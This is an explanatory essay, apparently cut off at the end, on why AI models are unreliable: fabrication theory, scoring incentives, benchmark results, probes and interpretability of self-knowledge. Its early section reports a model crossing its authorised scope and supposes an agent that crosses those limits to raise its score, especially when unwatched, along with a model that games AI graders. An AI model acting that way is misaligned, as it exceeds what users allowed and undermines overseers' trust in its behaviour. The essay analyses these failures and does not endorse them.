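Incoherence measures the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. If a model's squared bias falls from 100 to 4 and its variance from 36 to 16, its answers are less scattered than before, yet incoherence rises from 26% to 80%. The results suggest that larger models lose their systematic errors faster than their random ones, so the remaining failures on hard tasks are harder to anticipate. The result for reasoning length is also compatible with the benefit that Sinha and colleagues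 found, since thinking for longer could remove many mistakes even if those that remain are more random.

### Failures of ability and failures of aim

*The Hot Mess of AI* compares failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents, and failures dominated by bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. It isn't always obvious which kind of failure an unreliable agent is showing. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*). An agent's authorised scope is what its users have allowed it to do, such as which files it may change and which computers it may contact.

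If the model lost track of these limits halfway through a long task, that was an ordinary slip, and a longer horizon should make it rarer. The model might also have misunderstood what the user wanted. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi says that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what it has been asked for. He also says that it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will score highly. If an agent understands these limits and crosses them to get a better score, its aims differ from its user's, and making it more capable would make it better at pursuing them.

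Testers could try to tell these explanations apart by asking the agent to state its limits just before it acts, and by varying whether crossing them helps it finish the task. If it states them correctly and crosses them mainly when that helps, the problem lies in its aims, even if it crosses them only some of the time. A shop assistant who steals only when the manager is out is honest on most days. The thefts might look random to someone who saw only the totals, but someone who also knew when the manager was out could predict nearly all of them.

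## Why do models fabricate, and would more intelligence stop it?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that learning to predict text makes some false statements unavoidable at first, and that later training fails to remove them because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing.

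Models fabricate partly because they lack information. No amount of intelligence would let a model deduce a stranger's birthday, although a more intelligent model might be better at detecting that it lacks the answer. Models also fabricate because presenting guesses as facts can earn them a better score. Changing the scoring could stop this, which supports the view that unreliability is an engineering problem separate from intelligence.

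### Why true text can still produce false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that a *base model* (a model trained only to predict text) will make errors if it predicts well, even if everything in its training text is true. This is because writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. The model could avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, or by repeating passages it had read, but it would then predict new text poorly.

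Imagine a test of recognition. Half the statements in it are true ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random from a set $E$ of plausible errors. A base model can take this test if we count a statement as "accepted" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors in the set. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"), and let $\text{err}$ be the share of false statements in what it writes. Then

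$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. The model can accept a false statement, which means giving it a probability above $1/|E|$. That statement appears in the test with probability $1/(2|E|)$, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The model can also reject a true statement by giving it too little probability. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability on its low-rated statements as the training text does, but the true ones among them can have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, so the rest must go to false statements.

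A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. Calibration here requires only that the model and the training text assign the same total probability to the statements whose probability under the model is above the threshold. This is a weaker and different condition from stated confidence matching the rate of success. If the two totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would improve its predictions, so training tends to make $\delta$ small. A model that replied "I don't know" about every stranger would be badly calibrated in this sense, because people who write about birthdays usually state them.

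### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many errors to expect on *arbitrary facts*, which have no pattern to learn. They use a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a body of text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, then roughly 20% of new mentions will be about people whose birthdays have not appeared at all. The model has no information about these birthdays, but it will still supply dates about as often as the text does.

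If $\text{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose fact appears exactly once, the theorem says that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, that there is only one way to state it, and that new questions come from the same distribution as the training examples.

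If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training data, a perfectly calibrated base model will get at least about 18% wrong with 100 million training examples, and at least about 8% with a million. With 10,000 examples, the bound is below zero and sets no minimum. The usual summary, that the model will get at least 20% wrong, therefore overstates the bound. But the theorem also describes a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most slightly above $\text{sr}$ when $N$ is large, so the floor is then close to the best a calibrated model can do.

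In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result that left out questions and abstention. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound becomes vacuous when the training corpus is large enough, unless one adds a further assumption about probabilities. The 2023 result also assumes, roughly, that every unseen statement is as likely to be true as any other. This is reasonable for birthdays but less so for the native language of a novelist who grew up in Lisbon, which a well-informed reader could guess. A more intelligent model should make fewer errors on facts like this.

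Other fabrications come from a poor model rather than a gap in the training text. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models receive words as tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted one, so greater capability did remove this error. Invented references are harder to explain with the singleton bound, because authors and publishers mention most published works more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

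### How scoring rewards a guess

Developers train base models further, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods. The second half of the explanation is that this has not worked better because most tests reward guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that is 60% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.6 points if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Guessing is the better choice even if the model is only 1% sure.

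Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is $q$, a guess is then worth

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. For the model that is 60% sure:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from guessing |
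|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

At $t = 0.75$, guessing is worth $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty of 3 as 2.) The paper reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that none of the four reasoning benchmarks it examined gave credit for abstaining.

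Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is the *open rubric*, which states the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested it on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument. They used a simple remedy for fabrication, in which a model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The published scores imply these results when the question mentioned no penalty.

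| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed most of GPT-5's wrong answers but lowered its accuracy by seven points, so a company that looked only at accuracy would reject it. The same company would adopt the check if it used open rubrics, because under them the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

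### Is scoring really the cause?

Another result of the experiment fits poorly with the incentive explanation. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Perhaps earlier training had left them with a habit of guessing that one instruction could not undo, or perhaps they were bad at judging how likely they were to be right.

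*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) favours the second explanation. It argues that a language model represents patterns in text and cannot detect when a statement has no basis in fact. On this view, rewarding abstention only teaches the model which kinds of question are usually answered with "I don't know".

This goes too far. The disagreement between GPT-5's two answers was a usable sign of ignorance, and researchers have also found signals of uncertainty inside models. Training can use such signals. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Still, a model that learned to abstain on familiar kinds of questions might not abstain on unfamiliar ones, even with better scoring.

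Changing the benchmarks might also have less effect than Kalai and colleagues hope. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes the rewards used in training from the scores companies use to choose which model to release. New scoring rules change the training rewards only when a benchmark is also used for training, which does happen. The paper discusses a case, reported by Yin, in which training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, led to fabrication on tasks involving tools. The training rewarded only replies with the right number, so the model was never rewarded for declining to answer.

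*Why Language Models Hallucinate* blames public leaderboards, which is a convenient explanation for a developer, and three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Leaderboards do create pressure, but a company chooses its own training rewards and can resist it. OpenAI had already released a model that abstained far more than its predecessor and scored slightly lower on accuracy as a result.

### Is fabrication inevitable?

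In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reached a much stronger conclusion, that no language model can be free of fabrication, whatever its design or training. They define a "ground truth" as a rule that assigns one correct output to every possible input. They say a model hallucinates if, however long it trains, its output is wrong for at least one input.

The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which he invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models under consideration, treating each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and list all possible questions. Here are the first three of each, with numbers as answers:

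| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **5** | 5 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 3 | **8** |
| Ground truth | 5 | 6 | 9 |

We can build the ground truth by going down the diagonal and adding 1 to each answer. Model 0 is then wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on, so every model is wrong somewhere. A stronger construction makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point. Model 20 is then wrong about question 20 and every question after it, so each model makes infinitely many errors. Since a list can consist of a single model, the result applies to any model a computer can run.

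The mathematics is sound, but the ground truth in the proof is whatever rule makes the listed models wrong, and it has no connection with birthdays or physics. For any one ground truth that a computer can calculate, the program that calculates it gets every answer right. The theorem therefore rules out a single system that could learn every possible truth. If human thought is computable, it also rules out a person who could do this, and nobody takes that as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

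The proof also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong. Suppose users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth, and so on. Model 20 makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that a user asks one of the questions it gets wrong is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves more generally that, with enough good data and suitable algorithms, the probability of an error can be as small as we like. Kalai and Vempala had already noted that the mere existence of errors is trivial, because any model that gives every string some probability will occasionally write a false one.

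The definition also usually counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, since each input has only one correct output. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never fabricates, by giving it a calculator and a database of answers and having it say "I don't know" to any question these can't answer. It could abstain even on problems that no computer can feasibly solve, such as breaking a strong cipher.

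Some defenders of inevitability accept this but count abstaining as another kind of failure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that a model that refuses such a question reveals its incompleteness. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate, and treats silence as a failure to complete the task. Silence is a failure in that sense, but it is not fabrication. These arguments establish a limit on capability, and a system can abstain when it reaches that limit instead of making something up.

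*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) agrees that models could avoid many of the supposedly inevitable errors by saying "I don't know", but gives a better argument that some will remain. Any system that generalises applies what it has learned to situations it has not seen, and the world keeps producing new ones in which its generalisations may fail. A model could avoid this risk only by refusing every question that was at all new, and then it would no longer be generally intelligent. Occasional confident mistakes are therefore a likely consequence of general intelligence, though this argument does not explain why a model would invent a birthday after being told to answer only if it knew.

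### Do accuracy and fabrication move together?

OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini despite its lower accuracy. *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's article on the research, compares it with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

GPT-5-mini and o4-mini have almost the same accuracy, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. In the *Nature* paper, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini when both models' prompts stated how answers would be scored. It had previously declined to answer some questions that it would have got right.

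Among earlier OpenAI models, fabrication did not simply fade as capability grew. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise when it lacked the answer. But on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures, the hallucination rate rose from 16% for o1 to 33% for its successor, o3, according to the company's April 2025 system card. Accuracy also rose, from 47% to 59%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

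For newer models the best evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without any tools, and the instructions tell them that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect, and the model abstains on $a$ questions, then

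$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or abstained on, which can differ from the share of its answers that are false. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly and gets the other 10% wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. Another that gets 20% right, gets 40% wrong and abstains on the rest has a rate of 50%, although it makes four times as many false statements. By the same formula, the rates on SimpleQA were 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.

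A low rate does not require much capability either, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Small models can also fabricate the most. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could reply that a species was unknown. GPT-5-nano classified one species instead of replying that it was unknown, and the much larger GPT-5 classified five, a difference that could be chance. The small Llama-3.2-3b-instruct classified 92% of the species.

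Jackson and colleagues found that general intelligence, as measured by their company's index of other benchmarks, did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. We can follow the leading models for a year using the results since then. We calculated the percentages of wrong answers in the table from the other published scores.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
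| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 41% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

The labels in brackets are settings for how much computing a model uses. The Gemini 3 Pro row combines figures from Jackson and colleagues and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the GPT-5.5 row comes from an April copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October revision that removed questions most models had mastered, so comparisons across the versions are rough. GPT-6 Astra led the older version in September with a net score of 44. It was not among the three most accurate entries, and the third was 65%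 accurate, so GPT-6 Astra was wrong on at most about 21% of questions.

The share of questions a model gets wrong is the share it fails to answer correctly multiplied by its hallucination rate, so a model can fabricate less by lowering either one. Between GPT-5 and Fable 5.1, the share not answered correctly fell from 61% to 32%, while the hallucination rate fell only from 81% to 69%, so most of the improvement came from knowing more. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, accuracy rose by only about six points, but the hallucination rate fell from 88% to 11%. Gemini 4 Carbon fabricates much less mainly because it abstains or gives a partial answer on more than a third of the questions.

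Greater knowledge therefore does reduce fabrication, as the single-scale view predicts, but it doesn't determine what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. That behavior has changed quickly in Google's models, without their first having to know nearly everything, and slowly in another company's. The timing also fits the incentive explanation, because AA-Omniscience gave companies a prominent leaderboard that subtracts points for wrong answers, although nobody outside Google knows whether this influenced its training.

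Of the two newest models, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, as when a pharmacist is checking doses. A novelist collecting ideas might prefer Fable 5.1.

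## Do models know when they are wrong?

A model that states a falsehood may lack the fact, or have it and fail to produce it. It may also have some internal sign that it is guessing and answer anyway. These failures look the same to the user, but teaching the model more facts would fix only the first.

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) was an early test of whether models can predict their own errors. The researchers asked models to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models trained to predict their success could partly predict it on new kinds of task, but their calibration was worse there.

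### How a probe reads a signal inside a model

When a model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a list of thousands of numbers. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict something from such a list, in this case whether the model's answer is right. If $h$ is the list, the simplest kind of probe calculates

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

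where $w$ gives a weight to each number in the list and $b$ is a constant. The researchers mark many of the model's answers as right or wrong, adjust $w$ and $b$ until the probe's predictions match the marks as closely as possible, and then try the probe on new questions. The language model itself never changes.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) used probes to look for signs of error inside four small models. The signal was strongest at the tokens that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe at that point in Mistral-7B-Instruct had a discrimination score of 0.85, meaning it would rate a right answer above a wrong one 85% of the time. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.66, or 0.74 when the researchers took the reading at the answer itself. The best method based on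 token probabilities scored 0.75. The network therefore contained information about its errors that did not show up when it was asked to assess its answers.

The researchers then drew 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose one. This barely improved accuracy on trivia questions the model usually got right. But on questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer, or alternated between a right answer and a wrong one, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model knows an answer perfectly by an internal measure but is unlikely to write it even once in repeated attempts.

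These results don't prove that the model "knows" the answer, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Similarly, a blood test can reveal an illness that the patient doesn't know about.

Probes also transfer poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets and tried each on the other nine. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat the token probabilities, which are available without a probe. The exceptions were mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. This is evidence against a single internal signal for falsehood. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a probe could easily miss a popular misconception that the model had learned as thoroughly as any fact.

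### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Probing requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies keep private for most leading models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for unused knowledge using only models' answers. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club). A model *encodes* a fact if it can usually supply the fact after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It *knows* the fact if it can usually answer each of four questions without the passage. For the Oasis fact, two questions ask in different words where the band first played, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk.

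GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without thinking first. Across the models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

But the definitions exaggerate the gap. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests, but knows it only if it passes all four other tests. Suppose a model passes each test for 92% of facts, and the results are independent. It would encode over 99% of the facts ($1 - 0.08^2$) but know only about 72% ($0.92^4$), despite doing equally well on every test. In practice, a model that passes one test on a fact is more likely to pass the others, which makes this effect smaller.

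Two other results are more convincing. The leading models encoded obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 points worse. Models also had trouble answering the reversed questions, but when given a list of answers, they picked the right one as easily as they did for the direct questions. Many errors about Wikipedia facts therefore seem to be failures of recall. We can't conclude this about errors on a stranger's birthday, because the model may never have seen the date.

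### How a familiar name can lead to a fabrication

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the mechanism that determines whether a model answers at all. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of its network out of *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these influenced one another. To check their findings, they turned groups of features up or down in the real model and watched how its replies changed.

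When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default whenever a user asks something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

The researchers then turned up the known-answer features while the model answered the question about Batkin, and it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical", as if it were no longer sure.

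The mechanism can also misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers turned them down far enough, the model declined to answer. Recognizing Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

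Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in small models from Google and Meta. They identified one pattern of activity for familiar names and another for unfamiliar ones. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, adding the pattern for unfamiliar names made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar players, films, songs and cities. Removing that pattern made refusals much rarer. Adding the pattern for familiar names reduced them only slightly, so familiarity was not the only influence on whether the model answered. The patterns were present before Google trained the model to decline questions, which suggests that this training made use of an existing signal.

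The mechanism is only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues had to push the features far beyond their normal range to get interesting effects. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Nobody has shown that the much larger models of 2026 work the same way.

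### Are some neurons responsible for fabrication?

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of fabrication in individual neurons, the basic units of a network. For each of six models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They then trained a probe to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, with a penalty that forced it to rely on very few neurons. The probe kept at most 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

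The probes classified 70% to 84% of new trivia answers correctly using these neurons, compared with 56% to 68% using the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap", the probe for Llama-3.3-70B was right 97% of the time, but the probe for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B was right 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

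Turning the neurons up generally made models more likely to accept false premises, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of the truth, which would partly explain why models fabricate. But they acknowledge that simply suppressing the neurons is not an effective remedy.

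A follow-up, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for more caution. It repeated the search on two small Google models and again found neurons that helped to detect wrong answers, but suppressing them had little effect on accuracy. In one model, suppressing nine such neurons out of 348,160 lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a difference of only about one point. In the other model, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

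These figures don't show whether the models fabricated less, because the scoring counted a refusal as a wrong answer. A model would lose accuracy if it replaced some right answers with mistakes or if it became more cautious and withheld them. The search also did not isolate a unique set of neurons. Of the 22 it selected in one model across three sets of questions, 19 were closely correlated with neurons it had left out. Removing the selected neurons might therefore leave much of the same signal in place.

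### Is poor self-knowledge a gap in intelligence?

If recalling a fact and deciding whether to answer depend on different mechanisms, developers can reduce fabrication without teaching a model new facts. Ferrando and colleagues did this by making Gemma 2 decline nearly every question about unfamiliar names. This supports the view that unreliability is an engineering problem separate from intelligence.

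Judging what you know is arguably part of intelligence. *Position* (2026) argues that AGI needs an explicit memory like the one the hippocampus supports in people. It attributes fabrication to a lack of *metacognition*, its term for the ability to tell what one knows from what one doesn't and to keep track of where one's knowledge came from. On this view, a model that fabricates lacks a cognitive ability, however many facts it has stored.

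Each view is right about a different kind of repair. A developer can make a model more cautious in general, or make it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Similarly, a less sensitive smoke alarm won't go off when someone burns the toast, but it may miss a real fire, and only a better sensor can tell the two apart. The intervention on Gemma 2 mainly changed how cautious the model was, since adding the same "unknown" pattern also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

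Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimate how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones. They found that published methods of judging a model's factual answers usually have a discrimination (ability to separate right answers from wrong ones) between 0.70 and 0.85. If a model gets 75 of 100 questions right and its developer wants only five wrong answers, it must withhold the other 20. In their simulation, it would also have to withhold 39 right answers at a discrimination of 0.71, and about 21 at 0.85. The number of right answers lost becomes negligible only at about 0.95. They conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their true answers from their false ones.

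Gemini 4 Carbon got 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and only 5% wrong, which may be evidence that a model can avoid most errors without withholding so many right answers. If it would have got 68% right by answering everything, the same share as Claude Fable 5.1, it withheld about nine right answers per hundred questions to avoid 27 wrong ones. A model with a discrimination of 0.85 would have had to withhold about 22 right answers to avoid that many errors, so Carbon would have to be considerably better at recognising its errors. But if it could have got 80% right, it withheld 21 right answers to avoid 15 wrong ones, which is within the usual range for discrimination. An evaluator could find out how many it can get right by making it answer every question.

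Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested self-knowledge more directly. He borrowed an approach from research on animals, which can't describe their own minds. He tested whether models could make good use of information about their internal states, and he ignored what they said about themselves. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong signs that they could judge whether they would answer correctly and anticipate what they would say. But models of similar general capability differed in these abilities, perhaps because their developers trained them differently after the initial text prediction. General capability alone therefore doesn't seem to determine these abilities.

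Good results on such tests may not reflect self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model could do better by lowering its confidence on questions that look difficult. A student who skips every question about medieval history may avoid many mistakes without checking what she remembers. The familiar-name mechanism may be a similar shortcut, because a famous name suggests that the model knows the answer but doesn't prove it.

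The evidence favours treating poor self-knowledge as a real cognitive gap, distinct from missing facts or weak problem-solving. A model can store the right answer and still misjudge whether it has it, and making the model decline more often does not by itself improve that judgement. Nothing in these experiments shows that a model must improve at physics before it can get better at recognising its errors.

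Yona and colleagues suggest that a model could also give its best guess along with its level of uncertainty. This only requires estimating whether its answer would probably change if it were asked again, which is easier than determining whether the answer is true. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so it could have offered any of them as a guess. A model that gives the same wrong date every time, with no internal sign of doubt, would still state it confidently and would need to be taught the right date.

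## Do inconsistent answers show a lack of understanding?

Suppose a pupil solves $3x + 2 = 14$ but cannot solve $3x + 5 = 17$. Her teacher will probably conclude that she had memorised the first answer, because anyone who knew the method could solve both equations. The strongest argument that unreliability is a gap in intelligence applies the same reasoning to language models. On this view, if a model solves a problem but fails on trivial variations of it, its success must have come from something other than grasping the principle.

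Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, make a similar argument in their reply to the *Nature* article. They cite a lesson from cognitive psychology, that "producing the right output does not imply the same cognitive capacities". Pigeons can learn to separate photographs with people from those without, and can then sort photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly. The group also cites a study in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but people withheld judgment when the evidence was thin, while models tended to stay confident even when told that the evidence was uncertain.

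The argument holds only if the variation is trivial and the failure is an error of competence, not of performance (a slip in carrying out a method the model has). Three well-known experiments meet these conditions to different degrees.

### Defining a concept without being able to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument precise. Let $f$ be someone's interpretation of a concept such as the haiku, meaning a rule that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short exam can therefore test a person's understanding if it has enough questions to rule out the mistakes that people make.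 The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a *keystone*. A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after fake villages built to impress visitors, if $f(x) = f^*(x)$ for every $x$ in the keystone but $f \neq f^*$. Such a model passes the exam but misunderstands the concept in a way that no person would.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also got about 27% of the yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example wrong, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than chance. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme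 scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

A second test measured how often models contradicted themselves. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own text in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. By early 2025, then, some models rarely showed this kind of inconsistency. But a more consistent model can still make more mistakes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, but failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for V3.

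The study's main weakness is that it relies on a claim about people without testing any people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who could define these concepts would not make the models' mistakes. This is convincing for rhyme schemes but less so for psychological biases, which the models had to find in posts from an online forum called "Am I Overreacting". Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might easily disagree with an expert about whether a stranger's post is an example of it.

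The researchers also made the keystone harder by requiring some correct judgements as well as a definition, which helped only modestly. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then got ten more questions right. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each question would pass that test only about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

These models all date from early 2025 or earlier. In Yang and Wang's 2026 test, some models still noticed the flaw in a mechanics problem but then failed to act on it. GPT-6 Astra did not show this pattern.

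### Changing the names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used variations closer to the pupil's two equations. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers but not the steps needed to solve it. In other versions, they added clauses that made the question harder, or a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. These are the percentages of right answers for four of the 25 models.

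| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two harder clauses | Irrelevant clause |
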